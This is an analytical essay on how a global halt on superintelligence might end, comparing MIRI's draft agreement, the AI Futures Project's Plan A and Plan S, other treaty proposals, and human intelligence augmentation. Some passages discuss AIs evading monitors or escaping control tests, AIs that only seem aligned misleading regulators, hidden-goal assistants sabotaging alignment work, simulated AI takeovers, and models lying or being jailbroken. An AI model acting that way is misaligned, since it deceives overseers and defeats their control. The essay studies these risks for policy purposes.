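Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy the conditions on paper. But someone else might work just as hard to keep the agreement in place after AI had become safe to develop. If the condition were a period without serious AI accidents, they could cause an accident. If it were a global project that a particular country had to join, that country could prolong the agreement by staying out. MIRI's list includes a global project, which would probably need both the United States and China.

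One online reply to Bostrom argues that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when there was a global consensus either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This is probably what supporters of a pause want. But Bostrom worries that the people in charge would keep finding reasons to wait, and the reply gives no reason to think they wouldn't. Requiring a consensus makes the problem worse, because a single holdout can prevent one.

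Barnett's own argument contains a better reply. He thinks a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. If so, governments would have an enormous incentive to lift the halt as soon as they believed it was safe, and many of their citizens would want the cures that Bostrom describes. On his premises, the ban could become permanent only if the halt first produced a regime strong enough to suppress that temptation for centuries. Barnett recognises this and says he doesn't find a permanent ban particularly plausible.

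The veto that MIRI's draft gives the United States and China weakens this reply, because whichever of them was behind in AI might prefer that nobody build ASI at all. The more its rival stood to gain from ASI, the more reason it would have to veto ending the halt. None of the replies addresses this, so the objection about incentives is the strongest of the three. But it mainly supports the prediction that the halt would last years or decades longer than necessary. A permanent halt would require at least one of the two governments to object at any given time, and the other to put up with it.

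## Plans that schedule the restart in advance

One answer to the fear of a permanent ban is to decide how AI development will resume before halting it. Thomas Larsen's group, the AI Futures Project, published a detailed plan of this kind, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this strategy, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it. Its members put the chance that governments will do anything like it at 5% to 20%.

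Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a longer delay would be dangerous. The longer a deal lasts, the more chances governments have to abandon it. A secret project using the 1.5% or so of chips that inspectors failed to find might set off an intelligence explosion in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make the deal harder to enforce. The world would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might prevent. Alexander therefore wants governments to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

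### The steps of Plan A

The deal assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other. About 99% of the computing power useful for AI is in large data centres, so each government declares its own and lets the other inspect them. Data centres that train models publish logs of their work for rival companies, academics and foreign governments to read. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, describes these arrangements in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

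Companies can keep building data centres, so the overhang that worries Barnett and Belrose would grow every year. To deal with this, each government would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. Chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each government could seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

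| Scenario date | What happens | What must hold first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | AI development stops for about six months | The United States and China have agreed to a deal | Both governments |
| Early 2030s | Companies train steadily more capable models | Each side can verify what the other's data centres are doing | Both governments set a common ceiling, and national regulators approve their own companies' work |
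| Mid-2030s | Development stops at the level of top human experts | Models have reached the limit of what people can reliably control | Both governments |
| About 2040 | AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers | People are very certain that the AIs are aligned | Governments |
| After that | ASI | An alignment method that would provably work for ASI | Largely the aligned AIs |

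Reaching expert level takes about five years, although companies could have done it in 2030. Most of the improvement comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because people would still know the algorithms even if a government destroyed the data centres.

The 2029 start may already be too late, since Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because a breakthrough might come while the two governments were still negotiating.

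### What each step requires

Before companies' models reach expert level, the case for safety rests mainly on control, which Larsen also favours. Models from several companies monitor everything a model does. Other AIs try to evade these monitors, and engineers strengthen the monitoring whenever one succeeds. Kokotajlo expects this to work up to roughly the level of top human experts, because a human expert can still tell whether such a model has done the right thing. If control failed sooner, governments would have to stop at a lower level.

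During the long pause, researchers try to make the expert-level models honest and cooperative. They have time to clean up the training data and redesign the models so that people can follow their reasoning. Kokotajlo doesn't expect the models to be honest and cooperative in every situation, but he thinks they would be reliable enough for vast numbers of them to work on alignment without sabotaging it. He doubts that human researchers alone would finish that work within ten years, but he thinks a billion such AIs, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might need only a few.

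In the scenario, this work takes about five years. If it took longer, Kokotajlo says, governments could keep extending the pause, and nothing would force them to build ASI. Alexander says building ASI needs a higher standard of proof than handing power to aligned AIs. In the story, ASI follows soon after the handover, but he says this is just for "narrative flow", and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. So 2040 is a nonbinding estimate of when the work might be finished.

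MIRI's draft does not include this final step. Under that draft, the American and Chinese governments would decide whether to lift the prohibition. Under Alexander's version, people would make one major judgement about whether to trust the expert-level AIs, and would then rely heavily on those AIs to make the judgement about ASI. If people were wrong about the expert-level AIs, they might have no later chance to correct the mistake.

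### Who can stop a restart

Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others watch the published logs and object if something frightens them. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company developing a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which might make the AI much more capable and break existing alignment methods. If the Chinese regulator approved the work, the United States could protest, impose tariffs or refuse to invite China to the Olympics. It could also destroy China's new data centres, but China would presumably destroy America's in return, and both economies would suffer badly.

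Kokotajlo wants this last resort to be expensive so that governments don't use it over ordinary quarrels. He expects work that is only somewhat alarming to go ahead and terrifying work to stop, but regulators may not be able to tell the two apart. He thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous system, especially in the first years, when they have the least experience. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

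Kokotajlo also describes how one country might restart development alone. Several years into the deal, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and a new American president is enthusiastic about AI. American companies say they can now build ASI safely. China, Russia and Europe aren't convinced, but they think things will probably turn out fine, and they don't want to wreck the world economy over a danger that may not exist. So the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than today's race, since everyone would have had years to examine the evidence.

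That is probably right, but Plan A would end the halt very differently from MIRI's draft Agreement. Under the Agreement, China could veto the restart with almost no harm to itself, whereas under Plan A it would have to accept huge economic damage to block it. One government would therefore be much less likely to hold up the restart for selfish reasons, but a well-founded objection would also be easier to ignore.

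### Plan S

The scenario also sketches an alternative called Plan S, for "shut it down". Governments would forbid training new AI but let people keep using existing models. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, is most sympathetic to a version that halts progress for at least three to five years. After that, companies would scale up to expert-level AI and eventually to ASI, but much more slowly than under Plan A. He considers Plan S far better than the faster plans his group examined, though worse than Plan A.

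Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he thinks any deal could easily dissolve or lose most of its force. He puts the probability of this happening within five years at roughly 35% to 40%. If it happened after three years under Plan A, researchers would have spent those years studying increasingly capable AIs and using them for alignment research, and governments might have used them to make better decisions. Under Plan S, the world would have gained time but much less useful work. Lifland also guesses that a Plan S deal would be more fragile, because better AI could help people invent ways to verify and stabilise an agreement, but he isn't confident about this, since rapid progress could also destabilise one.

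Kokotajlo adds that governments using Plan A can adjust the speed of the public projects to stay ahead of any secret ones. If the public projects stopped altogether, a large secret project might eventually overtake them.

Role-playing exercises run by the AI Futures Project provide some evidence for Lifland's argument. The project has run about ten in which the United States and China start out wanting something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without requiring companies to publish their research. Few researchers could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress over several years. Then a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. This is plausible, and it would be a serious problem for MIRI's halt too. But the players were acting out what they already believed about alignment research, so the exercises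 don't test whether those beliefs are true.

Lifland's comparison also omits how much closer companies would be to ASI if Plan A broke down after three years. They would have much better models than under Plan S. Destroying the new data centres would help, but companies would still know how to build the models. So Plan A is better than Plan S in a breakdown only if the extra safety research outweighs this progress towards ASI. Some of the scenario's readers doubt that it does. One commented that the things current AIs do well, or are likely to do well soon, are not what limits the best alignment research.

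### Which plan would be easier to govern

Readers who prefer Plan S mostly argue that governments could carry it out. One summarised Plan S as a rule against training new AI until there is a "very strong consensus" that it's a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep deciding which systems are safe while companies kept developing AI. The same commenter thinks nobody has worked out how to write regulations that separate good safety cases from bad ones, and that Plan A makes sense only if governments turn out to be surprisingly competent.

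In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader imagined what this might look like. An Indian company publishes a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and the lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become more intelligent. The American safety agency has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish, and it is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and unfair treatment of American companies. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method. The president is busy with a war and a speech about the fish when, a month later, a test suggests that the method may make AIs more inclined to scheme.

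The story exaggerates a real problem. Each new method looks like a small change, and no regulator wants a diplomatic crisis over one. Publishing the research would help outsiders notice the danger, but somebody in government would still have to act on it. One participant in the discussion says that Romeo Dean, a member of the project, has accepted that algorithmic progress must be slowed mainly by regulation and that transparency can't be trusted to slow it enough. The reader who wrote the story would prefer to control chips and factories, which are physical objects that governments know how to find.

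A rule against all training is also easier to agree on. Any government can see why the line is there, whereas the parties to Plan A would have to negotiate a new line every time they raised the ceiling. One commenter worried that crossing the obvious line could weaken the deal itself. Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He says anyone who is really afraid of regulators' mistakes should choose Plan S, and that he might switch to it himself if he were convinced that international deals could last for decades.

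"Don't train" is a simpler rule than "train only what is safe", but this advantage is smaller than it looks. As MIRI's draft shows, officials enforcing the first rule would still have to make difficult technical judgements about research, thresholds and the use of existing models.

The larger problem comes at the end of the halt. Lifland points out that governments will need a system that can judge whether each new model is safe if they want to resume training, and the commenters think governments can't run such a system today. Plan S therefore postpones the difficult part of Plan A. The delay could still be worthwhile. The commenter who described Plan S as simple thinks several years without training would break the AI companies' momentum, so people would come to see training a new AI as dangerous. This commenter would feel better about Plan A if corruption in the American government fell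 after the 2028 election, or if AI began to improve public reasoning.

The same commenter cites the restrictions on human cloning and, to some extent, on nuclear power to show that Plan S is feasible. Barnett uses both as examples of restrictions that never ended. These cases are good evidence that governments can stop a technology, but not that they can restart it.

Some versions of Plan S would deliberately make a restart harder. The reader who told the story about India proposes destroying many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, so that rebuilding would take ten to twenty years. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he also saw how the halt could fail to end by deliberate choice. He imagined a world in 2040 where talks about restarting safely drag on without reaching agreement, while a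 secret project is a few years from automating AI research.

Lifland thinks governments should aim to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years even if the agreement to halt were very stable, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous. He does not give a test for deciding when to begin.

### Two other designs

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. During that time, governments would create international institutions to keep the prohibition from collapsing, and scientists would learn much more about intelligence and how to engineer safe AI. The plan sets a fixed period for this preparation, but development of more powerful AI wouldn't resume automatically at the end of it. Someone would first have to decide that the science was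 good enough to keep such AI under human control.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a proposal from the Existential Risk Observatory, would instead let companies keep training large models, subject to audits, until a network of government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable and paused development. Development would presumably restart when the institutes judged the risk acceptable again. This puts the same expert bodies in charge of stopping and restarting, but it leaves open what counts as acceptable, and institutes that had just warned of a catastrophe might be slow to declare the danger over.

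### Whether Plan A has a more definite exit

Plan A has a definite exit from its pause in 2029. Development resumes once each government can verify what the other's data centres are doing. Engineers can build and test the equipment needed for this, and both governments have an interest in finishing it quickly.

The next condition, control, is harder to check but still fairly concrete. A team can try to make an AI escape its monitors and report whether it got out. Nobody can be sure the team thought of everything, but regulators would have results to examine. Under MIRI's conditions, they would have nothing comparable until alignment is solved.

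Plan A's advantage mostly disappears at the last step. Scher and colleagues would wait for a consensus that alignment methods work, and Plan A would continue its pause until people were very confident of much the same thing. Neither proposal includes a deadline or a test that would settle the matter, so Plan A's pause could last as long as MIRI's if nobody ever became confident enough. Plan A postpones the hardest judgement until about 2040 and adds many easier ones before it.

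They would reply that this is the point of the plan. By 2040, regulators would have had a decade of practice, and researchers would have expert-level AIs to help them. If those AIs were trustworthy, people could judge much better than they could after a decade of MIRI's halt. Kokotajlo reports that people at MIRI expect the plan to go wrong before 2040, because officials would approve models that only seemed aligned. In that case the extra evidence would be worse than useless, since the AIs providing it would have reasons to mislead people.

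If the pause under Plan A never ended, people would still have many of the benefits that a permanent ban would otherwise deny them, because in the scenario expert-level AI cures diseases and roughly doubles the economy every year. They would feel less pressure to build ASI. But governments would have to prevent it in a world full of expert-level AIs and with far more chips than today, which would probably be harder to keep up for decades than a halt that stopped AI development earlier.

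## Ending the halt through human intelligence augmentation

Under Plan A, AIs do the last of the alignment work. MIRI's leaders would rather leave it to humans more intelligent than any alive today. Human intelligence augmentation is the use of biological or other technical methods to raise human cognitive ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares make their fullest argument for augmentation in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book. They think humans are nowhere near solving alignment, though they don't consider it unsolvable. They also think a researcher's belief in having a solution is poor evidence of having one. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they knew how to turn lead into gold, even though knowing ought to feel different from merely thinking you know. Scientists usually survive mistakes like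 this and can try again after a failed experiment, but with ASI they might not get a second attempt.

A few people have needed less correction than others. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might come to expect an idea to work only when it would. *If Anyone Builds It* describes them as people who would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and under budget unless it was going to.

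Yudkowsky and Soares prefer augmented humans to AI assistants because they expect augmented humans to keep human motives. Modestly augmented researchers would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. They would need to be intelligent enough to design an ASI deliberately, instead of growing one through training, but they wouldn't need to be superintelligent themselves.

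Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether human intelligence augmentation would work. They want humanity to invest in several approaches that don't rely on AI, and consider augmentation the most promising they know of. They don't ask supporters of a halt to accept it, and say that people who disagree about it can shut down frontier AI together and argue afterwards about whether to ban or subsidise augmentation. But they don't think augmentation could replace the halt, because even augmented researchers would need years or decades and would lose a race against AI companies.

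### Embryo selection

Parents can already buy one form of augmentation, embryo selection. A couple using IVF may get up to ten embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic differences to predict a trait, and the parents then choose which embryo to implant. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected this way in 2021. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* described a startup that sells selection for intelligence directly.

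The expected gain, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is the product of three numbers:

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × predictor accuracy among siblings × spread among siblings

The expected maximum is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n random draws from a bell curve tends to be. For ten draws it is 1.54. The accuracy, from 0 to 1, measures how well the score predicts IQ differences between siblings. The spread is about 10.6 IQ points, which is the population's standard deviation of 15 points divided by √2. The division is needed because the genetic variance among siblings is only half that of the population, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

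One company has reported an accuracy of about 0.45 for its score, after correcting for the noise in short intelligence tests. At that accuracy, the gain with ten embryos is 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or about 7 IQ points. The company keeps its exact method secret, so outsiders can't verify the accuracy.

| Polygenic score | Accuracy among siblings | Gain from 10 embryos | Gain from 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
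| Typical of the early 2020s | 0.22 | 4 points | 6 points |
| Ceiling in *Science fictions* | 0.37 | 6 points | 10 points |
| Best company figure | 0.45 | 7 points | 12 points |
| All common genetic variants | 0.57 | 9 points | 15 points |

The ceiling of 6 points comes from a sceptic, who says embryo selection for cognitive traits is not very effective. The company's figure is higher mainly because the company corrects for noise. Without that correction, its accuracy is about 0.36, just below the sceptic's ceiling. The two sides therefore disagree by only about one IQ point.

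Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, picking the highest-scoring embryo gains about half of it over a random choice, or about 7 points, the same as the earlier figure.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the best embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points above average. Polygenic scores have improved since then, but there is little room for further gains. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, calculated a limit of 9 points from ten embryos even if scores captured every effect of common variants. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, and even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for most couples.

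A gain of seven IQ points is slightly smaller than the average difference between two tests that the same person takes a month apart. Across a population, though, it would make people above 145 about four times as common among selected children as among others, if the spread of IQ stayed the same. But a gain of this size wouldn't produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Germline engineering

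Germline engineering changes the DNA that a child will have in every cell and can pass on. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the blogger tsvibt considers it the method that will work. tsvibt wants there to be many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

Scientists would build a genome with many favourable variants instead of choosing the best of ten natural genomes. They might edit a stem cell at many places, select whole chromosomes, or repeat in a dish the gene shuffling that normally produces eggs and sperm, keeping the best cells each time. tsvibt calls the last method iterated meiotic selection and thinks it could shift a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for choosing the best of ten genomes. If the score's accuracy is about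 one third, a shift of ten standard deviations would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

This calculation assumes that the effects of genes keep adding up far outside the observed range. Even if they do, 3.3 standard deviations is less than half of what tsvibt wants. The rest would have to come from gifted parents, better scores or luck. If many parents took part, luck could make up the difference for some children. Among a million children with this gain, if IQ varied as much as it does now, roughly 100 would reach seven standard deviations.

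Nobody can yet engineer embryos for higher intelligence. To grow into a healthy baby, a cell needs both the right DNA and the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. tsvibt calls getting this state right the main bottleneck. Editing is also at an early stage. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes. Raising intelligence would mean changing far more of the genome. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Anomaly of Herasight estimates that editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells tests for embryo selection, the main alternative to editing, so it has some financial interest in that estimate.

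### Enhancing adults and emulating brains

Adult gene editing would put favourable gene variants into the brain cells of living people. tsvibt's optimistic upper estimate of the gain is two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This is smaller than the gain from germline changes because many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood, and because many cells would not receive the edits. The editing tools can also damage DNA and are difficult to get into the brain. In the online discussion of Plan A, an early advocate of adult editing called their own proposal very overoptimistic and said it would need big breakthroughs.

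Brain-computer interfaces connect neurons to electronics. tsvibt doubts that adding a computer would make anyone much better at hard problems, since nobody knows how to write software that transforms brain signals in a useful way. Linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, might do more. When tsvibt wrote the overview in 2024, implants had fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect would probably have needed over a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded. tsvibt gives no estimate of the gain. A reader of Plan A suggested a gain of three to four standard deviations, but one of the scenario's authors didn't believe it and said the scenario would probably have been different if they had.

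Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. The simulated person could think faster and be copied, so the possible gain has no obvious limit. tsvibt thinks emulation would work eventually but take longer than germline engineering. Thinking depends on processes in neurons that last more than a few seconds, and scientists know little about them. An emulation that left out such details might also have distorted values.

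Brain emulation is hard to reconcile with a halt. tsvibt warns that even partial success could be a major advance towards AI. An emulation project would probably also need the large chip clusters that the draft Agreement would control. And a digital mind that can copy itself is close to what the halt is meant to prevent.

### A 45-year timeline

Suppose the halt begins in 2027 and governments choose germline engineering. They spend ten years developing usable methods, so the first augmented children are born in 2037. These children take 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, until 2062. They then work on alignment for ten years and solve it in 2072, 45 years after the halt began. This timeline is an illustration, and every number in it could be badly wrong.

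The first ten years might be about right if someone paid for the research. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a 2026 essay, tsvibt guesses that roughly $200 million to $1 billion could make strong germline enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. Another commenter offers what they call a wild guess of about 50 years, sensibly reasoning that scientists would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before they made larger changes to the next.

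The 25 years of childhood and training are more certain. A reader of tsvibt's *New cause area* estimated 20 to 25 years, and tsvibt replied that 15 to 20 might be enough, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at around age 20. The ten years of research are the least certain. Yudkowsky and Soares say only "years or decades".

Yudkowsky and Soares also want intelligence to rise slowly, to keep the augmented people's motives normal. With germline methods, this could mean waiting for a second generation, which would add about 25 years and bring the timeline to 70 years.

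Enhancing adults would remove the wait for children to grow up. If researchers needed 20 years to develop a method that works on adults, and the people who received it needed two years to get used to their new abilities, ten years of alignment work would finish in 2059 instead of 2072. If developing the method took only ten years, the work would finish in 2049.

But adult methods may take longer to develop. In a 2026 *FAQ*, tsvibt points out that billions of people already provide evidence of what different genes do, while nobody has similar data on ways to change an adult brain. Each experiment could take months or years, and animals are of little use for testing gains in human intelligence. tsvibt therefore expects adult methods to take decades unless governments fund an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

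On any of these timelines, governments that intend to use augmentation have good reason to start immediately. tsvibt imagines a 5% chance each year that someone builds a catastrophic AI. If augmentation made the world safe after 40 years instead of 50, the total risk would fall by about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, it would fall by only about 1 point, because the catastrophe would probably have happened before then. The calculation assumes that augmentation eventually removes the danger. If it does, making it available a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. The draft Agreement doesn't fund augmentation, so under its terms the 45 years might not begin when the halt did.

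The timeline also assumes that the halt survives for about eleven American presidential terms.

### Who would be augmented

A small group that was much more intelligent than everyone else might seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a reasonable worry, especially about people whose job is to create superintelligence. They think the risk is manageable if those people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives.

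These precautions suit adult enhancement better than germline engineering. A government can choose kind and honest adults to enhance, but it can't tell which embryos will grow up that way. It would have to wait until the augmented people were adults to choose among them, and the ones it rejected would be just as intelligent.

tsvibt would instead let anyone use the technology, because restricting it would be both impractical and unjust. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), tsvibt argues that wide access would help the majority to control people who do dangerous things. It would certainly be less likely to create a ruling caste. But governments would have no say over who became more intelligent, and some of those people would want to build AI.

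The sequel, which collects arguments against augmentation, describes a subtler danger. The first augmented people might form a close community, share the same blind spots and be overconfident. They might then be wrong about ASI and still persuade everyone else to let them build it. This seems more likely than a coup, and harder to guard against, because the plan requires other people to trust them.

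The United States and China would also have to trust each other's researchers, since either government could veto the end of the halt. If most of the augmented researchers were American, China might suspect that their solution served American interests, and its own scientists might not be able to check it. Both countries would probably need augmented researchers, which is a reason to share the augmentation technology from the start.

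### Law and ethics

Germline engineering is illegal in many countries. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In the United States, Congress has used spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would implant edited embryos. So before governments could use this method to end the halt on AI, many of them would have to end a prohibition on editing embryos that, like the halt, rests on safety fears and has no end date.

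Even embryo selection, which is legal in the United States, has many critics. Scientists are divided, and professional organisations have called the promises of companies that offer it premature and reckless (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). The science writer Philip Ball finds such a service sinister and objects to it in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*.

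The public may be more willing. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which 61% of people would screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But the choices were hypothetical and concerned selecting embryos, and people might feel differently about editing them. tsvibt expects the law to change because the same technology can prevent disease, which gives parents, doctors and investors a reason to develop it whatever they think about intelligence.

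Children can't consent to having their genes changed. tsvibt replies that scientists could also give them genes for good health and sanity. This is a reasonable answer for parents who want a healthy, clever child, but it's weaker when the purpose is to end a halt on AI. Governments would then need these particular children to become alignment researchers, and might pressure them or their parents. A voluntary programme would have to be large enough to succeed even if many of the children chose other work.

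### Whether greater intelligence would be enough

The plan depends on highly intelligent people being good judges of their own ideas. Einstein is a good example, but Isaac Newton, who was probably as intelligent as anyone of his time, spent years on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they want people more intelligent than Newton, but nobody has ever observed such people, so there is no evidence about whether their judgement would be better.

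One commenter on tsvibt's essay thinks current evidence points the other way. The commenter estimates that several million people have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. This suggests that high intelligence alone seldom leads people to share MIRI's priorities. It doesn't show that these people are bad at alignment, since many of them have other interests or don't believe in the danger. tsvibt says the most important doubt about augmentation is probably how it would affect strategic judgement.

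The second essay gives reasons to expect that augmentation would help people build AI more than it would help them align it. Researchers who want more capable AI can try many ideas at once and quickly see which ones work. Alignment researchers get less feedback, and each of them has to learn why many earlier ideas failed. Their work also seems to require patience, humility and suspicion of one's own reasoning, which IQ tests measure poorly. tsvibt compares increasing intelligence without increasing wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

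A halt would remove part of this problem, because nobody could lawfully do large training runs. It would do less about theoretical research on ordinary computers, which augmentation would probably speed up the most because it depends heavily on brilliant ideas. The draft Agreement's research restrictions would therefore have to restrain people much better at finding efficient methods than anyone its drafters had in mind. The halt could become harder to enforce just as those people began working to end it.

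tsvibt has several replies. Good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon can help one. More intelligent researchers would also find it easier to see that they were building something lethal, and might stop. And if opponents don't want to make people less intelligent in order to reduce the risk, they must believe that the present level happens to be the best one, which would be a strange coincidence.

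The surgeon analogy is the best of these. The argument from coincidence is weaker because society has adapted to people as they are. Its laws and habits might work badly after a sudden change in either direction, as tsvibt admits in the second essay.

tsvibt's answer to the problem of wisdom is to augment a great many people, so that some of them also turn out to be patient, humble and sane. This is plausible. But someone would still have to identify the wise ones, and by MIRI's own account ordinary people are bad at telling who has a sound idea about alignment.

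### Whether the plan only postpones the work

MIRI rejects the plan to build AIs that solve alignment, partly because it specifies who should solve the problem but not how. Critics can make the same objection to augmentation. One online commenter called augmentation a worse version of OpenAI's alignment plan.

If an AI assistant working on alignment has hidden goals, it may sabotage the work or seize power, and it can make thousands of copies of itself. If augmented humans fail to solve alignment, the most likely result is only that the problem stays unsolved, and the halt can continue. People also know a good deal about what humans want, including very intelligent humans. But humans take decades to grow up, and a halt may not last that long.

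Under both plans, governments would have to accept a solution that no ordinary person could fully check. Augmented humans would have one advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that they would rarely be overconfident, and others could test this. Officials could record the augmented researchers' predictions about bridges, vaccines and software projects for ten or twenty years and see how often they were right. A good record wouldn't prove that they were right about ASI, where nobody can check an answer safely, but it would be better evidence than anyone has about today's alignment researchers.

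### Augmentation as an exit condition

Governments could write augmentation into a treaty as a condition for lifting the halt. They might require, for example, that 1,000 people with an IQ above some level had worked on alignment for ten years. Like a fixed end date, this condition would be easy to verify but not very accurate by Finke's standards. Any country that banned germline engineering could also say that the treaty demanded something its laws forbade.

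Augmentation makes more sense as a way of meeting the conditions that Scher and colleagues list: a strong field of alignment research and a consensus that its methods work. Those conditions don't depend on who does the research. Governments wouldn't have to wait for augmented scientists to grow up if ordinary ones solved alignment in 2045, and they wouldn't have to lift the halt if the augmented scientists failed.

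A treaty could still give augmentation a smaller role. It could require the parties to fund augmentation research and to formally review the halt once the first augmented researchers had worked for some years. The draft does not currently require governments to reconsider the halt at any point.

The augmented researchers might also advise against ending the halt, and their work could make it easier to keep. tsvibt suggests that they could find ways to enforce a stronger ban, or bring about so much medical and material progress that fewer people would want ASI. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that ASI will eventually be built, but they would be leaving the question to people whose answer they can't predict.

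## Ending the halt when alignment science is mature

Governments will eventually have to decide whether the alignment research done during a halt has succeeded. MIRI would have them wait for a track record and a consensus among experts. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public call from October 2025, supports a prohibition until there is a scientific consensus and strong public support. Arnold, who defended MIRI's draft against Larsen, expects an international body to judge safety cases. Governments would need different evidence for each of these standards, and under any of them they could lift the halt too early or keep it for no good reason.

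### A track record and expert consensus

MIRI wants the alignment field to have spent years solving problems before anyone builds ASI. Scher and colleagues don't list the problems, but they mention several that developers have failed to solve in far weaker systems. Users can still jailbreak leading models by finding inputs that make them produce what their developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The field could start its track record with these problems. If nobody managed to jailbreak any leading model for five years, even for a large reward, researchers would have shown that they could make a model behave as they intended. But people can see and correct these failures, so success here would be much weaker evidence that researchers could do the same with ASI.

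Governments could measure consensus with a survey. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government that wanted to resume could point out that most respondents put the chance below 10% and call this a consensus. MIRI, which considers a 10% chance unacceptable, would disagree. To prevent this dispute, governments would have to agree beforehand on whom to survey, what to ask and how much risk to accept. For example, they might require that 90% of alignment researchers put the chance of catastrophe from a particular method below 1%.

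Choosing the experts would be the hardest part. Many of the people who know most about AI work for companies that would profit from a restart. After a twenty-year halt, most people in the field might also have studied under the same few teachers, and they could all make the same mistake. Requiring near-unanimity would guard against this but let a few pessimists block a sound solution. People who believed nobody should ever build ASI would have a reason to join the field and vote no.

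### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence requires a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, paraphrases this in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* as a consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely. The statement's own wording is more demanding, because even if a safe method exists, a company in a hurry could apply it badly, or thieves could steal the finished model. To predict that superintelligence *will* be safe, scientists would have to judge a particular project, including its managers, its security and the governments supervising it. Few AI researchers know much about these things. MIRI covers them in a separate condition on a monitored global project.

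Public support is easier to measure, at least in some countries. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in polling by the Statement's organisers, 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. But the signatories haven't said how much support for a restart would count as strong, or whether every country would need it. People in China might not feel free to answer a pollster honestly about a government programme.

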